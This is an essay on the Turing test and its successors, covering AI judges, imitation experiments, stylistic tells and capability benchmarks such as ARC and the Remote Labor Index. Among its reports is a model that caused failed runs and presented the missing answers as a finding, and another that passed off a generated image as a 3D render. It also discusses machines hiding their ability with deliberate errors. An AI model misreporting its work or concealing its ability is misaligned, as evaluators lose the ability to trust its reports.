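Newer models are much better at telling humans from machines in text. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave AI systems 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and asked which witness was human. The original judges had been right in 55% of these games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 76%, although neither could question the witnesses. Their training may have helped somewhat, because both came out after the models they were judging and could have learned from those models' writing.

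The persona prompt deceived these AI judges as well as people:

| Judge | Accuracy without the persona | Accuracy with the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| Human judges | 69% | 40% |

The most accurate judge was GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI-written text. It picked the human 89% of the time and did about equally well with and without the persona. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa passed with the people who questioned them, but they would have failed with GPTZero as the judge.

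Being very good at catching language models doesn't make GPTZero a better judge of intelligence. It relies on statistical patterns in wording typical of popular language models. ELIZA's wording has different patterns, and GPTZero spotted ELIZA only 59% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 spotted it every time. With GPTZero as the judge, ELIZA would come much closer to passing than GPT-4.5 would.

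Zhang and colleagues also found that simple statistical classifiers, trained on labelled examples, beat people on most of the tasks. Human judges recognised 46% of machine-written picture captions, while the classifier recognised 83% and was slightly better at recognising human ones. For word associations, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Can You Spot the Bot?* reports that people recognised 47% of machine answers and the classifier recognised 91%.

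Much of this advantage came from practice, since the classifiers had learned from thousands of answers and most of the people had no examples to learn from. When the researchers gave a classifier only as many examples as people saw in the practice round, people beat it on captions and did about as well on conversations, though it kept its lead on word associations. The classifiers were also less accurate on answers from AI systems that were not in their training data.

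### The Generalized Turing Test

In most tests with AI judges, the machine still has to pass as a person. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) removes people from the test. In its Generalized Turing Test, an AI model judges one hidden partner. Half the time the partner is another copy of the judge's model, and half the time it is a different model instructed to imitate that model. The judge can ask any questions before deciding whether the partner is a copy. The imitator passes if the judge does no better than chance, or beats chance by no more than a small margin that the researchers set.

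This keeps one feature of Turing's game, in which a human judge has to recognise another human. It also gives each model two scores, one for fooling other models and one for judging them. Mitropolsky and colleagues ran 2,160 games among nine models in spring 2026. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | Fooled the judge | Was right as the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 73% | 81% |
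| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 72% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 91% | 55% |
| Ministral 8B (Mistral) | 38% | 51% |

GPT-5.4 was the best imitator of the nine models but only slightly better than chance as a judge, so imitating and detecting are evidently different skills, at least for these models.

The experiment also helps explain why longer games don't always produce better verdicts. When Gemini imitated Claude Opus, Claude was right 40% of the time after one question and 90% after three or more. But Gemini kept fooling Ministral 8B, a much smaller model, no matter how many questions Ministral asked. Extra time helps only a judge who knows how to use it, and one who spends 15 minutes on small talk may learn little more than one who spends five.

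The researchers averaged the two scores to rank the models. The ranking matched the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from standard benchmarks, except that two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places. Human judges, by contrast, chose GPT-4o as the human about as often as they chose ELIZA.

The judges' questions may be part of the reason. In more than half of the games, the AI judge asked at least one question about maths, science, logic, coding or facts, which human judges seldom do. AI judges also asked a lot about style and identity. When the researchers told three of the leading models to ignore such cues, most results stayed about the same, but some changed, especially with Claude as the judge. The target matters too, because an imitator has to answer hard questions well to pass as a capable model but may have to get them wrong to pass as a person.

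This result gives some support to the idea that better judges would make imitation a better test of ability, but the evidence is fairly weak. The nine models differ so much in size and strength that almost any sensible test would separate the top from the bottom. A model could also lose because it had never seen the writing of the model it had to imitate, which wouldn't mean it was less intelligent. When the researchers let imitators talk to a copy of their target beforehand, the ranking hardly changed, but some imitators did worse, perhaps because they copied the target's quirks too heavily.

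### The human witness

In a three-party test, a machine's score can rise because the human witness failed to seem human. At the first Loebner contest in 1991, one of the two human witnesses was Cynthia Clay, who answered questions about Shakespeare. According to Shieber, three of the ten judges took her for a machine, at least one of them because she seemed to know more about Shakespeare than any human would. No program in 1991 could have discussed the plays as she did, so that judge also overestimated what machines could do. The same reasoning often works with language models, as the students and online participants found when they picked the witness who lacked knowledge as the human.

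Ordinary chat can also mislead a judge. In one of Rathi and colleagues' games, a student mentioned bringing chips and guacamole to a Friendsgiving, a Thanksgiving meal with friends. The judge thought nobody would bring that, found the replies robotic, and was 100% confident the student was an AI. Zhang and colleagues showed judges whole conversations between two people, and the judges called them human only 64% of the time.

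The writer Brian Christian thought human witnesses should prepare. In *The Most Human Human* (2011), he describes being a witness at the 2009 Loebner contest in Brighton. The organisers advised him to be himself. He considered this naive, because the programmers had spent years learning from earlier conversations, and he spent months preparing. The software showed judges each letter as the witness typed it, so he typed fast, said a lot, and interrupted the judge instead of waiting for his turn as a program would. He won the prize for the most human of the human witnesses. The journalist Charles Platt, who had won the same prize in 1994, said he did it by being "moody, irritable, and obnoxious".

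Christian's and Platt's accounts show how much a witness can choose to do, but their prizes don't prove that preparation works, since nobody knows how they would have done without trying so hard. In a passage that Jones and Bergen quote, Christian predicted that the contest to watch would be the one after machines first passed, when people would come back "More human than ever". Jones and Bergen's own witnesses, who took part for course credit or a fee, had no such preparation.

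A minority of unmotivated human witnesses can change the result of a test. Suppose a machine passes if judges pick it as the human in at least 50% of games. They pick it in 40% of games against witnesses who make an effort and 80% against witnesses who type one bored word at a time. If every witness makes an effort, the machine fails. If a quarter are bored, its win rate is 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 80% = 50%, and it passes. The machine has not improved, and judges still identify it in 60% of games against witnesses who make an effort.

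Including ELIZA in the experiment only partly protects against this, because even a bored person will usually beat it. A better check would be whether the machine wins mainly against a few particular people.

A bad human witness also affects the result more when the machine is closer to passing. Zhang and colleagues ran live three-party games with GPT-3.5 and asked some of the human witnesses to imitate a machine. Judges still picked the human every time, because the witnesses could not reproduce GPT-3.5's habits, which remained obvious in its own replies. Judges began to make mistakes when the researchers replaced GPT-3.5 with a Llama 3 model without its usual safeguards and the human witnesses no longer posed as machines.

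Witnesses may account for part of the gap in accuracy between Jones and Bergen's two groups. The students judged other students, and the online participants judged one another. The students could have been more accurate because they were better judges or because they were more convincing as humans. Researchers could find out by having each group judge the other.

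## Which features of style give a machine away?

When Jones and Bergen asked judges to explain their verdicts, the judges most often mentioned how a witness wrote. They cited linguistic style in 27% of verdicts (for example, a witness "had a typo") and the flow of the exchange in 23% (for example, a witness kept avoiding questions). Many judges had only a gut feeling and wrote things like "can just tell". The judges mentioned knowledge and reasoning much less often.

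A tell is a feature of a message, such as its length, its punctuation or a typing error, that a judge takes as a sign of a human or a machine. One judge, for example, picked a witness as the human "because they made an error". The tells judges used most often were not the most reliable. Judges tended to be right when they mentioned how a witness handled questions, such as always asking one back, or what a witness didn't know.

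Judges also drew opposite conclusions from rudeness. Some chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. But in one of the sample games in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a judge who was 87% confident rejected a real person in favour of ELIZA and explained, "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile". Another judge, also 87% confident, chose GPT-4.5 over a person because the model had "human vibes" and the person had "human imitation vibes".

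The Finnish experiment gives a better idea of which clues helped judges spot the machine, because judges gave a reason after each pair of answers. Segersven and Henttonen sorted these reasons into five groups and calculated an identification ratio for each, which is above zero if judges were right more often than wrong.

| What the judge relied on | Choices | Right choices minus wrong ones | Identification ratio |
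|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories, tastes or feelings | 73 | +10 | 0.14 |
| Language, such as slang, grammar or typing errors | 58 | −20 | −0.35 |
| Known or supposed habits and limits of language models | 24 | +7 | 0.29 |
| Experience of the physical world | 14 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −1 | −0.11 |

Half of the judges looked first at language, and it misled them badly. In the other 120 choices, judges were right 16 more times than they were wrong. The table is only a rough guide, because the two researchers at first disagreed about how to classify 39% of the choices.

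In one exchange, a judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One answer, in colloquial Finnish, advised not worrying so much about what others think. The other, in more standard language, recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge chose the first as the human's because it lacked a comma and used colloquial word forms. Segersven and Henttonen cite this as an example of how judges went wrong. These judges would have done better to ignore the language, since they expected a machine to write in a particular way and the model had instructions to write differently.

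### Mistakes on purpose

Turing wanted a machine to hide its "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic by making deliberate mistakes, but these have to be mistakes a person would be likely to make. The answer in his sample dialogue, 105621 instead of 105721, is what someone gets by forgetting to carry a one from the tens to the hundreds. An answer of 12 would also be wrong, but few people would make that mistake. Turing noted that a machine with a mechanical fault would probably give itself away by making the wrong kind of mistake.

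In the 1952 broadcast, Turing suggested two more tricks: waiting a bit before answering and making spelling mistakes. Programmers later used both. According to *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016), an early chatbot called Julia paused as if typing and left some errors in its messages. The winner of the first Loebner contest misled judges partly with fake typing errors, according to *Learning to Play* (2026).

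*Human-Computer Conversation* explains that the Loebner contest's rules came to control typing speed so that programs would not give themselves away by typing too fast. Slow typing can also limit how much a judge gets to ask. Philip Maymin, who entered the contest in 1995, slowed his program's typing so much that one judge had time for only one or two questions. This gave the program fewer chances to make a revealing mistake, though it was no better at conversation.

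Flawless spelling is a useful sign of a machine because people seldom write for long without a mistake. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, cites a study in which only about 11% of exam essays by native English speakers had no spelling mistakes. Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, who ran several Turing test contests, concluded that "the occasional spelling mistake seems to add human credibility".

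A lack of errors is stronger evidence of a machine when the judge sees more text. Suppose people make one slip every 40 words on average and a machine never makes any. A person will then write a ten-word message without a slip about 78% of the time, so a perfect message multiplies the odds that the witness is a machine by only about 1.3. But a person will write 100 words without a slip only about 8% of the time, so 100 perfect words multiply the odds by nearly 13. If the machine's makers add the right kinds of errors at the human rate, this evidence disappears, however long the game lasts.

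### What does it mean to hide ability?

Adding typing errors makes a machine harder to detect without making it more capable. After the first Loebner contest, *The Economist* asked who needed a machine that couldn't type. Fostel similarly concluded in a 1993 paper, which Kabbach quotes, that humanlike typing errors were a major step towards passing the test but "not a convincing step towards intelligence". Fostel also imagined an alien robot that had absorbed all of Earth's libraries, media and daily conversations. It would fail the test because it would surpass any person intellectually.

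Hayes and Ford complained that to pass the test, a program must hide whatever it does better than people. This requirement also makes scores hard to interpret. As a machine becomes more capable, its score may rise at first because it stops giving foolish answers. Beyond a certain point, more ability can lower its score unless it also gets better at acting less capable.

The judge also can't detect hidden ability from the transcript. One machine might forget to carry the one in Turing's sum, while another adds correctly and then subtracts 100. Both would answer 105621. If the judge asks about an obscure chemical reaction, a machine that knows no chemistry and one that could design a new drug might both reply that they dropped the subject at school. A judge can learn less about a machine's abilities the better it hides them.

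To hide its ability well, a machine has to know which facts most people remember, which sums they can do in their heads and which words they misspell. A witness who had never heard of Paris would seem as odd as one who could list its mayors since the Revolution. A convincing show of ignorance is therefore evidence that a machine knows a lot about people, but poor evidence that it could do their work.

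Kabbach argues that this is not a defect, because Turing wanted to study ordinary human intelligence and ordinary people make mistakes. On this view, Turing was trying to model the human mind, which is a different project from making a machine correct and exceptionally able, which Kabbach calls "artificial smartness". That is a reasonable defence of the test as a tool for studying people, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether a machine has reached AGI, since spelling correctly wouldn't make such a machine less useful.

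Kabbach also thought models such as ChatGPT were unlikely to pass, because companies build them to give correct answers: "who needs machines that make mistakes?" Kabbach acknowledged that developers could train models to make humanlike mistakes, but expected that finding the right ones would be a serious scientific challenge. The persona prompt turned out to be enough, probably because the models had already learned from human writing how people make mistakes.

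### Differences that judges miss

Zhao and colleagues name the two reasons why a judge may fail to tell a machine from a person. In a failure of encoding, the text contains no information that distinguishes the two, so even a perfect judge could only guess. In a failure of readout, the judge overlooks or misinterprets information that is there, and a better judge might succeed.

Zhao and colleagues paired 119 answers from GPT-4 and 120 from GPT-5 with people's answers about eight short stories. The stories came from the Strange Stories test, which asks people to explain what a character was thinking or doing in a situation such as a lie, an ironic remark or a misunderstanding. Half of the human judges had to pick the human's answer and half the machine's, and each judge explained the choice. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also each judged the pairs that contained their own answers. A simple statistical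 classifier picked the human's answer using 12 features, such as length, typing errors, punctuation and repetition, which the researchers chose because judges had mentioned them.

The classifier measures how much information the 12 features contain, and the judges' sensitivity (d′) measures how much of it they used.

| | GPT-4's answers | GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the classifier | 98.3% | 92.5% |
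| d′ of people picking the machine | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| d′ of people picking the human | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| d′ of the model itself picking the machine | 0.79 | 2.09 |
| d′ of the model itself picking the human | −1.11 | 2.01 |

Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ from choices between two answers, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from two-party tests. A d′ of 1.10 means people correctly picked the human's answer about seven times in ten, and 0.27 means they did so just over 55% of the time.

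GPT-5's answers were more like people's than GPT-4's were, but the classifier still got only about nine of the 120 GPT-5 pairs wrong, compared with about two of the 119 GPT-4 pairs. Most of the failure to identify the machine came from overlooking differences that were present in the answers.

The classifier's success shows that the texts contained information that distinguishes machine writing from human writing. Failure would not have ruled this out, because the texts might have differed in a feature other than the twelve measured.

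Zhao and colleagues also examined how judges went wrong. The classifier gives each feature a weight, which shows how strongly the feature points to a human or a machine. The researchers fitted a second statistical model to predict the judges' *choices* from the same features, which gave a second set of weights. They then compared the two sets:

alignment = (e₁r₁ + e₂r₂ + … + e₁₂r₁₂) / (‖e‖ × ‖r‖)

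Here e₁ to e₁₂ are the classifier's weights, r₁ to r₁₂ are the judges' weights, and ‖e‖ and ‖r‖ are the magnitudes of the two weight vectors. An alignment of 1 means judges relied on the right features in the right proportions. If typing errors were the only useful feature and judges looked only at length, alignment would be 0. If they looked only at typing errors but took them as a sign of a machine rather than a human, it would be −1.

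When people tried to pick the human's answer, their alignment fell from 0.70 with GPT-4's answers to 0.35 with GPT-5's. On the same task, GPT-5 scored 0.92 and GPT-4 scored −0.76, which explains GPT-4's negative d′. GPT-4 detected the difference in length between the two answers but tended to pick the longer one as the human's. The longer answer was usually its own, so GPT-4 was wrong more often than not.

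The comparison between people and the classifier is somewhat unfair, because the classifier learned from labelled pairs and each person saw only one pair. GPT-5 may also have had an advantage in recognising its own writing. GPT-5 did not judge GPT-4's answers, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from better judging in general. Different groups of people wrote the human answers in the two rounds, which could explain a little of the change.

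A bigger limitation is that the models gave single written answers instead of chatting live, and had no persona prompt. Such a prompt would have removed some tells, while follow-up questions might have revealed others. But GPTZero's success with the transcripts of Jones and Bergen's games suggests that judges overlook differences in live games too. A machine can therefore pass without writing like a person if judges overlook the differences.

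### Do judges know which tells they use?

The reasons judges gave Jones and Bergen are useful only if people know the reasons for their own choices. Zhao and colleagues tested this by comparing the features that judges mentioned in their explanations with the features that predicted their choices.

People explained their choices moderately well when judging GPT-4's answers. The alignment between the reasons they gave and the weights behind their choices was 0.62 or 0.64, depending on the task. Their explanations were less reliable for GPT-5's answers. When they had to pick the machine's answer, the features they mentioned matched the ones that predicted their choices no better than chance. The 27% figure for linguistic style is therefore a fair record of how judges thought they were choosing, but only a rough guide to what influenced their choices.

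GPT-5 was a better judge than people, but its explanations matched its choices less well, with an alignment of only 0.30. It could usually name the features that mattered, but it got the direction of some of them wrong. For instance, it cited greater detail as a sign of a machine, yet it tended to choose the more detailed answer as the human's. Its advice on how to spot a machine might therefore be misleading.

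### Why lists of tells go out of date

In this experiment, GPT-4's answers were longer and more repetitive than people's and had fewer typing errors. Length was the most useful sign of GPT-4, but it hardly helped to identify GPT-5, whose answers differed little from people's in length. The best signs of GPT-5 were dense punctuation and, again, a lack of typing errors.

Many judges behaved as if they were following such a guide. With GPT-5's answers, they still gave considerable weight to length and made little use of punctuation and typing errors. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people had learned how older models wrote and had not adjusted to newer ones. The results for frequent chatbot users support this explanation, because those users relied on punctuation and typing errors instead of length when they had to pick the machine's answer. But the researchers did not follow the same people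 over time, so frequent users may have been more observant to begin with.

People can also remove tells deliberately. Once they know that machines write tidy paragraphs, they can write a prompt that forbids them. Developers can also train a model against a judge. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) includes instructions for a judge that scores how closely a model's message matches a particular person's earlier ones. The judge must compare grammar, capitalization, punctuation and misspellings, and must not reward polished prose unless the person writes that way. A message much longer or shorter than the person would probably write cannot get a high score for style.

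This scoring covers nearly all the tells that separated GPT-4 and GPT-5 from people in the short-story experiment. A model that learned to score well would make about as many typing errors as the person it was imitating. If judges still believed that machines never make typing errors, they would take each error as evidence that the model was human, as the Finnish judges did with colloquial language.

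## What took the test's place?

By 2026, how human a program seemed was no longer a good guide to how capable it was. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA, but with only a basic prompt it did no better at passing for a person. GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, does difficult work without pretending to be a person. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. People can check a proof line by line, whether or not the prover sounds human.

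Researchers had been proposing replacements for more than twenty years when The Skeptic's *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* called for a new benchmark in September 2026. Most proposals came before any language model had passed a controlled test, and each was meant to fix a particular fault in the Turing test.

### Winograd schemas

The Canadian computer scientist Hector Levesque objected in 2011 that the Turing test rewards evasion. In free conversation a program can joke, change the subject or answer a question with another question, as PC Therapist and Eugene Goostman did. Levesque wanted questions that any adult would find easy, that had one right answer, and that a program could not dodge. He called them Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, who had published an early example in 1972.

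A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two. Both contain a pronoun that could refer to either of two things, and changing the word changes which one it is:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too *big*. What is too big? (The trophy.)
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too *small*. What is too small? (The suitcase.)

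Grammar doesn't help, because both sentences have the same structure. A program that always picks the first noun gets one sentence of each pair right, which is no better than guessing. People get both right because they know an object has to be smaller than its container. Levesque thought a program would need a great deal of everyday knowledge like this, and he tried to exclude schemas that a program could answer by checking which words often occur together.

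At a contest in 2016, programs needed 90% to win the $25,000 prize, and the best entry scored 58%. Two years later, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le at Google tried a much simpler method, which used a language model and no store of facts about containers:

1. Replace the pronoun with each candidate, which gives "because the trophy is too big" and "because the suitcase is too big".
2. Have the language model calculate how probable each version is as a piece of English.
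3. Choose the more probable one.

This solved about 64% of a standard set of 273 problems. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues trained a stronger language model, RoBERTa, on tens of thousands of similar problems and reached 90%. RoBERTa couldn't hold a conversation and didn't have general intelligence.

Some of the schemas were easier than they looked. In one schema, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" removed in the first version and repaired in the second. People often write about removing trees and repairing roofs, so a program can tell what "it" refers to from those word associations alone. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found clues of this kind in about one in seven of the 273 problems. Such clues can't explain most of the score, so the models had probably learned something about how objects behave, but much less than Levesque had expected success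 to require. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had developed the challenge with him, later helped write its history, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, had already suggested what he called the employment test in 2005. He argued that human-level AI would have to be able to do most of the work that people do for pay, so researchers could measure progress by the share of jobs that machines could do acceptably.

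The proposal addresses two of Hayes and Ford's complaints about the imitation game. It gives credit for partial success, since a machine that can do a tenth of all jobs scores higher than one that can do a twentieth. It also doesn't require a machine to conceal its strengths, so one working as an accountant can add at full speed.

Nilsson wanted a single system that people could teach as they teach a new employee. But by his measure, the share of jobs machines can do, a thousand separate programs that each did one job would score as well as one system that had learned all thousand.

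The employment test remained little more than a proposal for about twenty years. Machines could do so few whole jobs that the score would hardly have changed, and judging the work would have been expensive.

### ARC

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought that skill, whether at conversation or at a job, was the wrong thing to measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can produce skill at any known task with enough training data or hand-written rules. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. He also criticised the Turing test for relying on judges who had no clear definition of intelligence themselves.

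Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to fill every area completely enclosed by a green outline with yellow. The puzzles contain no words, and each has its own rule, so neither fluent talk nor a memorised answer should help.

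AI systems did poorly on ARC for about five years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved roughly a fifth of the hidden puzzles. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved 76%, or 88% with far more computing power. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the contests, then released a harder set of puzzles, and later a third edition, ARC-AGI-3. This edition replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by trying things. The score depends on how many actions this takes compared with people.

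GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that the model was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, quoted one launch-day verdict that "AGI is here". According to MindStudio, a software company, the ARC Prize team called the result a genuine advance in interactive reasoning but warned that a perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence. MindStudio also notes that Astra used an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, while the older models on OpenAI's chart were tested under less favourable conditions. The chart therefore exaggerates the improvement over those models, but not Astra's own performance.

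The result is impressive by Chollet's own definition, because learning an unfamiliar game in few moves is close to what he meant by intelligence. But the more developers train a model on games of the same general type, the more familiar the test becomes to it.

### A scale and a score

The Turing test gives a verdict of pass or fail and doesn't specify how broad or how good a machine's abilities must be. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to fix this in their 2023 paper *Levels of AGI*. They noted that language models could already pass some versions of the Turing test, and concluded that it was not enough to identify AGI. They rated systems separately on generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks a system can handle, and on performance:

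| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | At least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least as good as the top 1% |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

On the scale Morris and colleagues proposed, a chess program can be superhuman and still narrow, while the ChatGPT of 2023 sits at the lowest level of *general* AI, "emerging". The scale makes arguments about AGI clearer, since two people who disagree may find that one means "competent" and the other means "expert". But Morris and colleagues left the choice of tasks to a future benchmark that researchers would keep extending, so the scale can't settle where a given model belongs.

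*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Dan Hendrycks and many colleagues, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and supplies tasks to test for it. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists use to design intelligence tests for people. The list has ten areas, each worth 10% of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed.

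"A Definition of AGI", a 2025 paper, scores AI models on ten cognitive abilities, with 100% representing the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Both scored about zero for storing long-term memories, because neither could keep learning from experience as a person does. A five-minute imitation game would not reveal this, because the whole conversation fits in the model's working memory.

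Adding up the scores for the ten areas lets strength in one make up for weakness in another. A model with full marks in nine areas and zero for storing memories would score 90%, yet it couldn't remember a new colleague's name the next day. Fares Fourati has proposed a way of combining the scores that penalises uneven profiles, which cuts GPT-5's score to about 24%. Which method is better depends on whether general intelligence is more like the sum of separate abilities or is limited by the weakest one.

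### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, published the same month, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced something close to Nilsson's employment test, but limited to work done on a computer. They were from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. Some of them, including Hendrycks, had also worked on *A Definition of AGI*.

Most of the projects came from people on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The researchers bought samples of these freelancers' past work and kept 240 projects after checking them. Each consists of the client's brief, the files needed for the job, and the professional's finished work. The projects include product design, architecture, animation, audio editing and data analysis. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the whole set is worth about $144,000.

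The judging works like this:

1. An AI agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version of the work.
2. Three evaluators each compare that version with the professional's, with up to 20 minutes to do so.
3. Each decides whether the AI's version meets the brief at least as well as the professional's, and whether a reasonable client would accept it.
4. The majority verdict counts. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI succeeds.

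This somewhat resembles a three-party Turing test, because a person compares a machine with a human. But the evaluators know which is which, and they judge only whether the machine's work is good enough, so it gets no credit for seeming human.

The researchers first tried giving evaluators a checklist for each project, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional, so the test still relies on human judgement. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. That shows little when almost everything fails, because two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the work would also agree about 94% of the time. Agreement will be a more useful check now that models succeed more often.

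Manus, the best agent in October 2025, had an automation rate of 2.5%, which came to six projects. Those six were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value, so they were mostly small jobs. Across all the agents, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In one set of architectural images, the house looked different from view to view.

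GPT-5 scored 57% on the test in *A Definition of AGI* but 1.7% on the index. *A Definition of AGI* uses a well-educated adult as its standard, whereas the index compares each project with the work of a specialist in that field. Few well-educated adults could design a ring in 3D, animate an advertisement and mix a soundtrack to a professional standard, so an ordinary person working alone might also have scored close to zero. A low score on the index is therefore weak evidence that a machine lacks general intelligence, but a high score would be strong evidence of broad ability.

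Scores rose quickly in 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page, gives the later figures:

| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
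| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% |

Some of the early rise came from a better setup for the agents. For the July results, they had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. As with the persona prompt, this raises the question of how much credit belongs to the model. The question matters less here, because a client can use a good floor plan whatever tools the agent had.

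The July tests also showed that appearances can mislead whoever judges the work. One task was to produce a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive image, but it had used an image generator instead of rendering its 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice. The researchers also tried an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. The AI judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, but the Center for AI Safety thinks it overrated the newest ones because checking such work properly takes the same skill with professional software that the agents lack.

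The index leaves out some kinds of remote work, including jobs done in a team, work whose results take time to appear, and jobs that involve talking with the client, such as tutoring. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with a score of 100% might still do worse than people at these.

### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on work its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Each task has a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet, and Epoch would hand the task to a model only if the model met all of them (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October 2026, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

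The mistakes were often failures of judgement. While running a small experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart where the human designer drew a simple one.

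A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. The index evidently doesn't measure something that matters in this kind of work.

A model can meet more than 80% of the requirements without completing a single task, because completing a task means meeting all of its requirements. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all 20 is 0.82²⁰, or about 2%. With a 98% chance on each requirement, it would complete the task about 67% of the time. Progress on a test like this can therefore look slow for a long time and then very fast.

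Epoch's result also depends partly on how it chooses tasks. Hong and colleagues removed one, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch always removes the tasks that models can do, models will always fail the ones that remain. "No model passed any task" therefore sounds worse for the models than it is, though the finding is still useful for knowing which of Epoch's jobs need a person.

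### Have the goalposts moved?

People who think that AGI has arrived, or nearly arrived, often complain that sceptics move the goalposts. When a machine passes a test that was supposed to require intelligence, they say, sceptics claim the test was never a good one. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is known for the joke that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Hayes and Ford, who opposed the Turing test, made a similar complaint in 1995 that the field of AI failed to recognise its own successes.

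The usual reply is that each pass revealed something the test didn't measure. Chess is the clearest example. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would also have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and want to talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could only play chess. Hofstadter had been wrong about what chess requires, and it would have been silly to call Deep Blue generally intelligent just to keep an old standard. RoBERTa's success with Winograd schemas is a similar case.

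This reply is too convenient if people can use it after every result, but it is more convincing when critics gave their reasons in advance. Many critics, including Hayes and Ford, Nilsson, Levesque and Chollet, criticised the Turing test or proposed alternatives well before language models passed it under controlled conditions in 2025, so nobody can accuse them of changing their minds because a machine passed. That accusation is fairer against anyone who accepted the test as decisive until then and dropped it afterwards without saying what they had got wrong.

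ARC is a harder case, since its makers have openly produced new editions as models mastered the old ones. When o3 did well in 2024, the foundation said that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. This makes moving the goalposts a method, with each new edition built around tasks machines still can't do. The drawback is that the search for such tasks might never end, because a machine able to do nearly all intellectual work could still fail at some odd little task, just as French's helicopter fails the Seagull Test.

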